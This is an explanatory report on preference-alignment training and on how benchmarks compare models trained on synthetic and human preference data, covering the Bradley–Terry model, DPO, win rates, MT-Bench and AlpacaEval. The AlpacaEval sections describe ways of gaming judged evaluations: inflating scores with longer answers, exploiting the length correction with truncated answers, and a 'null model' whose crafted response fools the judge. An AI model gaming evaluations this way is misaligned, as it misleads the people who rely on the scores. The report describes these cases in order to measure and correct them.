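# Benchmarks for preference-aligned language models, and how synthetic preference data is compared with human data

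## Preference data, alignment training and the comparison at issue

Preference alignment is a late stage in training a language model. After the model has learned to continue text and then to follow instructions, it learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, with the better response marked. Ivison, Wang and colleagues note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that developers have used this kind of training on many models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.

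Human preference data are preference pairs in which people chose the better response, whether people or models wrote the responses. Synthetic preference data are pairs in which a model chose the better response, wrote the responses, wrote the prompts, or did several of these. Synthetic pairs cost far less, but measuring whether they produce an equally good model is harder than it seems.

### One pair on its way through training

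Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person comparing the two answers chose GPT-4's.

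Before training a model on such pairs, developers usually put it through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. Writing those examples is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is seldom one correct text. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers turned to comparisons.

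In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt, and a labeller, either a person or a model, chooses the better one. The person or model that writes the responses is called the generator. The South African pair differs from this recipe because its responses come from two different models, and neither has to be the model being trained. This is common when developers reuse public datasets.

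A language model can label preference data with a simple setup. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave an off-the-shelf model the instructions, the text and both responses, then used the probabilities it assigned to the outputs "1" and "2" as a graded label, such as 0.6 and 0.4. Because the order of the responses can sway a model's choice, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF is the same procedure with a model as the labeller.

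### From choices to a reward

A choice between two texts is not yet something a training algorithm can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

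Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The expression $y_w \succ y_l$ means that the labeller judged $y_w$ better than $y_l$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3, a difference of 1.2. Since $\sigma(1.2) = 1/(1+e^{-1.2}) \approx 0.77$, the model predicts that about 77 in 100 labellers would choose Ramaphosa. Rewards of 11.5 and 10.3 give the same prediction, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards, and a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself.

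Nobody observes the true rewards, so developers estimate them with a reward model. This is typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. They train it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters, $r_\phi$ is the reward it computes, $\Delta_\phi$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. With the rewards above, the South African pair adds $-\log 0.77 \approx 0.26$ to the loss before averaging. If the reward model had scored the two answers the other way round, the pair would add 1.46. Training therefore moves the rewards towards the order the labeller chose, even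 if the labeller was wrong.

The reward model then takes the labeller's place. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that the scores rise. The full objective has a brake built in:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

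The language model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on.

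### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward $r$, the objective above has an exact solution: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by a normalising term $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

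$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the optimal language model for that reward. The awkward term $Z(x)$ involves a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. The term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

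$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss, with the reward expressed as how much more likely a response has become since training began. At the first step $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the predicted preference is 0.5. Suppose that later the log-probability of the Ramaphosa answer has risen by 4 and that of the Zuma answer has fallen by 8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket is $0.1 \times 12 = 1.2$ and the predicted preference is 0.77, as before. Updates are larger for pairs that the current model orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could make the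 model degenerate.

DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run than PPO. PPO has the advantage of training the model on responses it has just written, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on each of five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks. The choice of method also affects how a synthetic dataset can influence a model. PPO uses the dataset's responses only to train the reward model, whereas DPO directly trains the model to make those responses more or less likely, so the generator's style can influence the model more directly.

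### Three parts, each human or synthetic

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) represents a preference dataset as a set of triples. Each triple contains a prompt, a group of candidate responses, and a preference signal, which this report calls the label. Each part can come from people or from a model, independently of the others.

Lee and colleagues changed only the labels in existing datasets, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection of conversations between people and an AI assistant. They kept both responses to each conversation and had Google's PaLM 2 choose between them. Other datasets use prompts from people, but models write the responses and label them. In a fully generated dataset, a model writes the prompts too.

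Some preference data falls between human and synthetic. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) group the pairs in a private set of human choices by how the chosen response differs from the rejected one. They fit a small reward model to each group, adding noise to protect individual records. Then they have a language model write several responses to each of a set of public prompts, and pick a reward model at random, with a higher chance for those fitted to larger groups. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, unless the gap between their scores is too small to trust. No person sees these new pairs, but the reward models that label them are fitted to human choices.

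| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment comparisons | People | People | Readers' votes |
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | People, in conversation with a model | Model | People |
| The same pairs in Lee and colleagues | People, in conversation with a model | Model | Model |
| Gao and Yang | Existing public prompts | Model | Reward models fitted to human choices |
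| Fully generated data | Model | Model | Model |

The dataset in the second row fits both definitions given at the start, because a model wrote the responses and people chose between them. Ivison and colleagues count it as human, and it belongs on the human side in comparisons of human and model labels. Calling a dataset "synthetic" therefore does not show which part a model supplied. A finding about model-made labels on existing pairs may not apply to data in which a model also wrote the responses.

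### Why developers want to know

The plainest reason to use synthetic preference data is cost. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the price of one human label at about $1 to more than $10, and of one model-made label at under a cent. UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic dataset, has 60,908 pairs. At those prices, labelling that many pairs would cost from about $61,000 to more than $600,000 with humans and less than $610 with a model. Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated, more cautiously, that model labelling was over ten times cheaper.

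Human labels also take time to obtain. Developers often buy them through vendors, which involves contracts, delays and a limited supply of suitable annotators. For research, the delay can matter more than the cost, because every new training idea needs a new round of comparisons. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) offered simulated annotators so that researchers could test a method without recruiting anyone.

Privacy is another reason to use synthetic preference data. Real prompts can disclose a person's health or identity, and people's choices between answers can reveal their beliefs. Gao and Yang use differential privacy, a formal limit on what an output can disclose about any one record. Changing one record can raise the probability of any given outcome to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Once the synthetic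 dataset exists, others can train any number of models on it, by DPO or PPO, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Cheap labels are of little use if they train a model to do the wrong thing. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out as the dataset grows, but a labeller that always favours long answers will produce a reward model with the same bias, however many pairs it labels. The rule slightly understates human bias. In *AlpacaFarm*, both human and simulated annotators preferred longer outputs and lists, though the simulated annotators also had some biases of their own. The human check on that project came from only 13 crowdworkers.

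### The comparison in its simplest form

Synthetic preference data can be compared with human preference data by training two copies of the same starting model with the same method, one on each kind of data, and comparing their responses to the same new prompts. The copy trained on human data is the real-data baseline. If the datasets differ in several ways at once, the comparison cannot show which of those differences changed the responses.

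Lee and colleagues came close to this design. On three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels for the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small model, with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. For summarisation, however, the two reward models started from different checkpoints, because each kind of label gave slightly better accuracy from a different one.

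Lee and colleagues' main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's response to a fixed opponent's. The judge is the person or model that compares responses during evaluation, and here the judges were people. A model whose responses the judge prefers on 540 of 1,000 prompts has a win rate of 54%, and 50% means that the two sides are level. The opponent can be the other copy, which compares the two directly, or a third model such as the SFT model, in which case each copy has its own win rate and the two rates are compared. They did both for summarisation and helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, evaluators instead marked each response as harmless or harmful, since many pairs of responses were equally safe and a forced ranking would have meant little.

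Most of the evidence on such comparisons comes from four kinds of test. Tests on held-out preference data measure how often a trained model ranks two responses as people did, using pairs that were not in its training data. Chat benchmarks give the trained model a fixed set of prompts and use another language model to judge its responses. In human voting, people read responses from two models and choose the response they prefer. Reward-model benchmarks test the reward model alone, by checking whether it scores the better response in each pair higher.

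These tests can give conflicting results. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2. The one trained on human labels matched 79.3% of held-out human choices between summaries, compared with 74.2% for the other. But people who compared summaries from the language models trained with these reward models had no clear preference.

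## Tests built from human preference datasets

The oldest way to test a preference-trained model is to hold back some prompts from a human preference dataset, have the model answer them, and ask a judge whether each answer is better than the one people preferred. Because the win rate is measured against these fixed human-preferred answers, its meaning depends heavily on who wrote them.

### Where the references come from

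The three usual sources are Reddit TL;DR, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection (HH) and OpenAssistant.

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues filtered about three million such posts down to 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, some written by the post's author and others by various models. They hired and trained the labellers themselves, and usually had one person label each pair. When two people labelled the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time.

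TL;DR offers two possible references, so win rates on it are not always measured against the same summary. Rafailov and colleagues compared their models' summaries with the one the post's author wrote. Gao and Yang used the summary that labellers had preferred in each pair, which may come from a model. Both call the result a win rate on TL;DR.

The HH dataset comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part, which has about 118,000 comparisons, they chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part, which has about 44,000, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, so the response they rejected is treated as the preferred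 one. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work.

For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers to write both sides of the conversation. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which 8,576 are synthetic. Volunteers also ranked competing replies to the same message, and the team combined their rankings using a ranked-voting method. The preferred reply is therefore usually written by a person, although a small group of contributors supplied much of the data and some may have used automated tools. Gao and Yang took 712 test examples from the English part.

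### One evaluation, step by step

The trained model first has to answer a prompt, such as "what is 7 plus 2", one of the HH prompts that Rafailov and colleagues used. The tester must choose a temperature, which controls how random the answer is and can change the test result. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. On TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model had a win rate of about 61% at temperature 0 and their PPO model 57%, but at high temperatures the PPO model could fall to the level of the base model without fine-tuning. The tester also sets a maximum length, which cut off some of the DPO model's HH answers mid-sentence.

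Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine, then rambled on about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method".

Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. They gave it the query and the two responses, labelled A and B in random order, and asked which was more helpful. GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison and then answer with a single letter. On HH, Gao and Yang instead asked which response was "more helpful and harmless", so a cautious refusal could win even if it would lose on helpfulness alone.

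The reference answer to this prompt was "11". GPT-4 called it direct and accurate and preferred it to the model's correct sum, which counted as a loss for the model.

The last step is to divide the wins by the number of prompts. On a test of 712 prompts, one wrong verdict moves the score by only 0.14 points. As with labels, random mistakes largely cancel out, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for short answers, does not.

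### What 50% means

A win rate of 50% puts the model level with the reference, which is a high standard only if the reference is good.

The TL;DR references are casual summaries by people who wanted advice. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. The references received a 7 only 23% of the time, against 45% for summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback. In the same 2020 study, labellers preferred the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to the reference on 61% of posts and the larger model on about 70%, or 65% after an adjustment for its longer summaries. In Lee and colleagues' later study, models trained on either human or model labels won about 80% of the time, so beating the TL;DR reference has not been an achievement for some time.

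The reference answer on HH typically comes from a 2022 model. When a user asked for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement, the response the crowdworker preferred began by saying it might not be able to write one. Rafailov and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model wrote a long paragraph that listed the Civil Rights Movement among its own consequences, then reached the length limit. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's response. Over the whole test, the DPO model won more than half the time against responses that came mostly from models many times its size. Gao and Yang later trained the same base model with DPO on HH's human data and measured a win rate of 38.7%, but they used a different judge (GPT-4o), different wording and a different sample of prompts. It would be unwise to read much into whether a score is above or below 50%.

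The starting model affects the win rate even more. Gao and Yang measured models without any fine-tuning against the same OpenAssistant references, and the win rates were 2% for Pythia-2.8B, 7% for Gemma-2-2B, 16% for Llama-3-8B and 48% for Qwen-3-4B. A final score of 50% would be a gain of 48 points for Pythia-2.8B but only 2 points for Qwen-3-4B, so win rates should be reported with the starting model's score.

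Comparing a copy trained on human data with one trained on synthetic data raises a further problem. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before they train it on the pairs. The copy trained on HH then imitates the same kind of writing that supplies the test's references, and perfect imitation would score about 50%. If a newer and stronger model wrote the synthetic responses, the other copy imitates better writing and can easily score above 50%, even if the synthetic labels are worse than the human ones. Its higher score would reflect better responses, but the improvement would come from the model that wrote the synthetic responses rather than from the labels.

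### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The same held-out data allow a test with no judge and no new writing. The tester gives the trained model both responses in a pair and checks whether it ranks them as people did. For a model trained with DPO, the two rewards in the DPO loss supply the ranking. Over $N$ held-out pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})} > \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}\right]$$

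where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The constant $\beta$ drops out because it multiplies both sides. Guessing gives 50%.

The best achievable accuracy is well below 100% because the labels are noisy. Suppose that each TL;DR labeller independently picks the better summary with probability $p$. Two labellers then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so the observed agreement rate of 72% implies $p \approx 0.83$. Under that assumption, even a model that always knew the better summary would match only 83% of the labels. Some pairs are harder than others, which can only lower this limit. An accuracy of 75% on such data would therefore be at most about 8 percentage points below the best possible score.

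Ranking two given texts correctly is a different skill from writing a good one. In the South African pair, suppose training has lowered the log-probability of the Ramaphosa answer by 2 and that of the Zuma answer by 14. The model ranks the pair correctly, with the same margin of 12 as in the earlier example, but it is less likely to give the right answer than before training. Writing can suffer badly, as it did with Rafailov and colleagues' version of DPO without the weighting, whose summaries of Reddit posts consisted largely of the word "when" repeated over and over.

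Held-out accuracy also favours the baseline trained on human data, because its training pairs and the test pairs come from the same labellers and generators. If those labellers tended to prefer responses with broken links, a model that learned the same preference would score higher. A model trained on synthetic data that scores lower is worse at predicting this group's choices, but it does not necessarily write worse responses.

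### People as judges

People can judge responses to the same prompts in place of a model. Lee and colleagues showed evaluators a prompt from the test data with responses from several models, and had them rank the responses from best to worst without ties. Ranking three responses gives three pairwise comparisons, and the evaluator only has to read the post once.

Forbidding ties gives every comparison a winner, but it hides how sure people were. When two responses are equally good, the choice is close to a coin toss, and many such prompts pull the win rate towards 50%. A result near 50% can therefore come from prompts that were too easy to separate the models. Rafailov and colleagues let evaluators answer that they could not tell, but asked them to do so rarely, and only about 1% of judgments were ties.

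For harmlessness, where many responses are equally safe, Lee and colleagues instead reported the harmless rate, the percentage of a model's responses that evaluators marked as harmless. This rate doesn't compare responses with a reference, so an old and weak reference cannot inflate it, but it does depend on how provocative the prompts are and what evaluators consider harmful. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so the harmless rate means little without a measure of helpfulness.

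Human labellers' standards can also drift over a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised model and the reference summaries in most batches, and the win rate in these comparisons stayed roughly constant. Comparing human win rates collected months apart is risky without such a check.

### How closely GPT-4 matched people

Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge most of their results, so they compared its judgments with people's. They recruited 25 volunteers, most of them Stanford students with technical backgrounds, and each compared 25 pairs of TL;DR summaries. Each pair matched a summary from the PPO model at temperature 0 with one from the DPO model, the SFT model, or the PPO model at temperature 1, which they expected to perform poorly.

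GPT-4 judged the same pairs with two prompts. With the simple prompt, its task was to pick the summary that better covered the important points. The concise prompt added the requirement that the summary leave out unimportant detail, because with the simple prompt GPT-4 picked long, repetitive summaries more often than people did.

| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
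|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (simple) agreed with a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 (concise) agreed with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agreed | 65% | not measured | 87% |

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and was a reasonable proxy for them. The agreement rates support this conclusion, but the win rates support it less well. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 ranked DPO below PPO, while people ranked it above. With either prompt, GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate at least 11 points lower than people did. A judge can agree with people on most pairs and still get the overall result wrong if its disagreements mostly favor the same model.

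The highest agreement rates are the least informative because they come from the most lopsided comparison. People preferred PPO at temperature 0 to PPO at temperature 1 in 83% of judgments, so a judge that always chose temperature 0 would have agreed with them 83% of the time, only slightly below GPT-4's 85% or 86%. The DPO comparison is a better test because the two models were close. Always choosing DPO would have matched 58% of human judgments, while GPT-4 matched 67% to 70%. Comparisons between a synthetic-data model and its real-data baseline are also likely to be close.

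The study only compared models' summaries with one another. It did not test GPT-4's judgments of HH dialogues or of comparisons with human-written references, although Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 for both. They chose the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those of human judges, and they warned that the prompt affects the score.

Later work has not always heeded that warning. In 2026, Gao and Yang used the simple prompt for TL;DR, word for word, with GPT-4o as the judge. They justified using a model as the judge by citing earlier findings that strong models' verdicts correlate with people's. GPT-4o may not have GPT-4's bias toward long summaries, but a correlation found on other prompts cannot show whether it does.

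### What these tests are still good for

In 2026 the tests still suit narrow experiments on small models. A researcher can take two copies of Pythia-2.8B that differ only in their training data and compare their win rates against the same references, with the same judge and settings, to see which dataset moved the model further. The comparison can be run in an afternoon on a modest budget, and older papers give a rough idea of what to expect.

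Held-out accuracy is more specifically useful when a developer wants to reproduce the preferences of a particular group. For example, a hospital that cannot release its staff's choices between answers might want a synthetic dataset to stand in for them. Agreement with the staff's held-out choices is then close to a direct measure of success, and a general chat benchmark would not measure it.

The old references are poorly suited to comparing stronger models. Once two models both beat them 90% of the time, only the remaining tenth of the prompts can show much difference between the models. An easy fix is to drop the references and have the judge directly compare the two trained copies' responses to the same prompts. All three datasets have also been public for years, so a recent model's original training data may include the test prompts and even the references.

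## Chat benchmarks scored by a language model

Unlike the tests built from human preference datasets, chat benchmarks have no human-preferred reference answers. The judge either compares each answer with one from a strong model or grades it without a comparison. Papers on preference training have often used four such benchmarks from 2023 and 2024: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench. Scores from those years are outdated, but they still show how the benchmarks behave.

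### MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

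In the usual form, GPT-4 grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average over its 160 answers. Zheng and colleagues also described a pairwise form, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. They warned that single grades may miss small differences between two models and are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge changes.

GPT-4 graded maths answers poorly. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. The answers it was grading could mislead it even on an elementary problem that it could solve by itself. The failures fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step before judging, and to 3 when it was given a reference solution.

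MT-Bench's size is a more lasting problem. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured how well several benchmarks distinguish between models. They resampled each benchmark's verdicts 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for every model's score, and defined separability as the share of model pairs whose intervals did not overlap. For 20 leading models of April 2024, MT-Bench's separability was 22.6%, or about 43 of the 190 possible pairs. Its ranking still correlated well with human votes, because a ranking can be roughly right even when the order of most neighbouring models is uncertain.

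### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from *AlpacaFarm*, which combined public test sets to approximate the prompts people had typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. The demo prompts could not be released for privacy reasons. In its tests, *AlpacaFarm* found that the combined set ranked models much as the demo prompts did.

| Source of instructions | Number |
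|---|---|
| Self-instruct test set | 252 |
| OpenAssistant test set | 188 |
| Koala test set | 156 |
| Anthropic's helpful test set | 129 |
| Vicuna test set | 80 |

OpenAssistant and Anthropic's helpful data together supply 317 of the test's 805 prompts, or 39%. Training a baseline on either human dataset therefore exposes it to prompts like many of those in the test, which may give it a slight advantage over a copy trained on synthetic prompts.

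Many of the instructions are easy. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) found that only 6% involve coding and 3% maths, while more than 20 are requests for recipes and one is a question about the capital of Australia.

*AlpacaFarm* measured win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, with 13 simulated annotators as judges. The first AlpacaEval leaderboard kept Davinci003 as the opponent and used GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 uses the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge.

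The judge receives the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge gives 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another, the win rate is 60%, although the model won only one of the two. With 805 prompts, sampling error gives a win rate near 50% a 95% interval of at most about 3.5 points either side. That was enough for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 to separate 83.2% of Li and colleagues' model pairs.

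### The length-controlled win rate

*AlpacaFarm* did not correct for answer length because people also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, models could rank higher on it by giving longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they prompted it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

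They wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Simply discarding prompts with unequal lengths would waste most of the data, so they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$q(y=1) = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

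Here $q(y=1)$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model $m$ to the opponent $b$, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$. The function $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the difference in overall strength that remains after the other two terms have done their work.

The length term divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences. Applying $\tanh$ then keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra word matters less once an answer is already much longer. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length is associated with winning for this model against this opponent.

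In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is how hard instruction $x$ is for the opponent, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much the model's chance of winning depends on that difficulty. For instance, if the opponent is much better at coding than at other tasks, this term can account for the resulting variation in the model's chance of winning across prompts. Including the term makes the estimates of the other terms more precise.

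The length-controlled (LC) win rate drops the length term and averages over all the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\mathrm{LC}}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. The opponent scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fitted the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

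Suppose two copies of one model differ only in their preference data. The copy trained on human data writes answers the same length as the opponent's. On a given instruction, the copy trained on synthetic data writes an answer one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Let the instruction term be 0 for both copies, and let $\phi_{m,b}$ be 1 for the synthetic-data copy.

| | Model term | Length term | Raw | Length term set to 0 |
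|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-data copy | 0.1 | 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Synthetic-data copy | 0.2 | tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 | 72.3% | 55.0% |

Adjusting for response length shrinks the synthetic-data copy's lead from nearly 20 points to 2.5, so most of the raw lead came from longer responses.

Dubois and colleagues found real cases of this on the leaderboard of March 2024. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model wrote answers 28% longer than the opponent's on average and had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus had 40.4% and Snorkel's model 30.0%. The models that dropped the most places were mainly open, preference-trained ones, which suggests their developers had, knowingly or not, trained them to write longer answers.

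### What the correction cannot remove

The regression in AlpacaEval's LC win rate corrects only for length. Judges also tend to favor lists and answers in their own style, even when the lengths are equal. If a synthetic dataset comes from GPT-4 Turbo or a related model, training on it may teach a model phrasing that a GPT-4 Turbo judge rates highly, and the LC win rate will still include that advantage. Dubois and colleagues noted that developers could add terms for other biases.

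Length control also leaves some of the length effect in place. When Dubois and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, its length-controlled (LC) win rates were 18.2%, 25.3% and 30.3%, respectively. The detailed answers may have been better. A regression on verdicts cannot directly distinguish useful extra material from padding, and if a model writes longer answers when it has more to say, the regression can attribute to length an effect that comes from content.

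A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, keeping intact only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriately low for a nearly useless model. But a simple regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

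Another attack targeted the judge instead of the regression. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that a "null model", which gives the same specially crafted response to every instruction, reached an LC win rate of 86.5%. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such a response by accident, but the result means that a very high AlpacaEval score alone does not prove that a model is good.

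Nor can any correction to the verdicts make the instructions harder. SimPO, a preference-training method related to DPO, gave a striking example in 2024. Lin and colleagues collected scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for the same model after SimPO, and for its much larger sibling:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Arena-Hard | WB-Reward | WB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 20.6 | −14.6 | 45.7 |
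| The same model after SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 41.1 | 21.0 | 60.4 |

All four measures, including WildBench's two metrics, WB-Reward and WB-Score, show a real gain from SimPO, but only AlpacaEval ranks the small model above the large one. Lin and colleagues attributed this ranking to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its judging prompt. The two models were about level on WildBench's information-seeking and creative tasks, which are very common in AlpacaEval.

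### Arena-Hard-Auto

Li and colleagues wanted to build a harder test without writing it by hand. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then grouped the rest into 4,000 topics.

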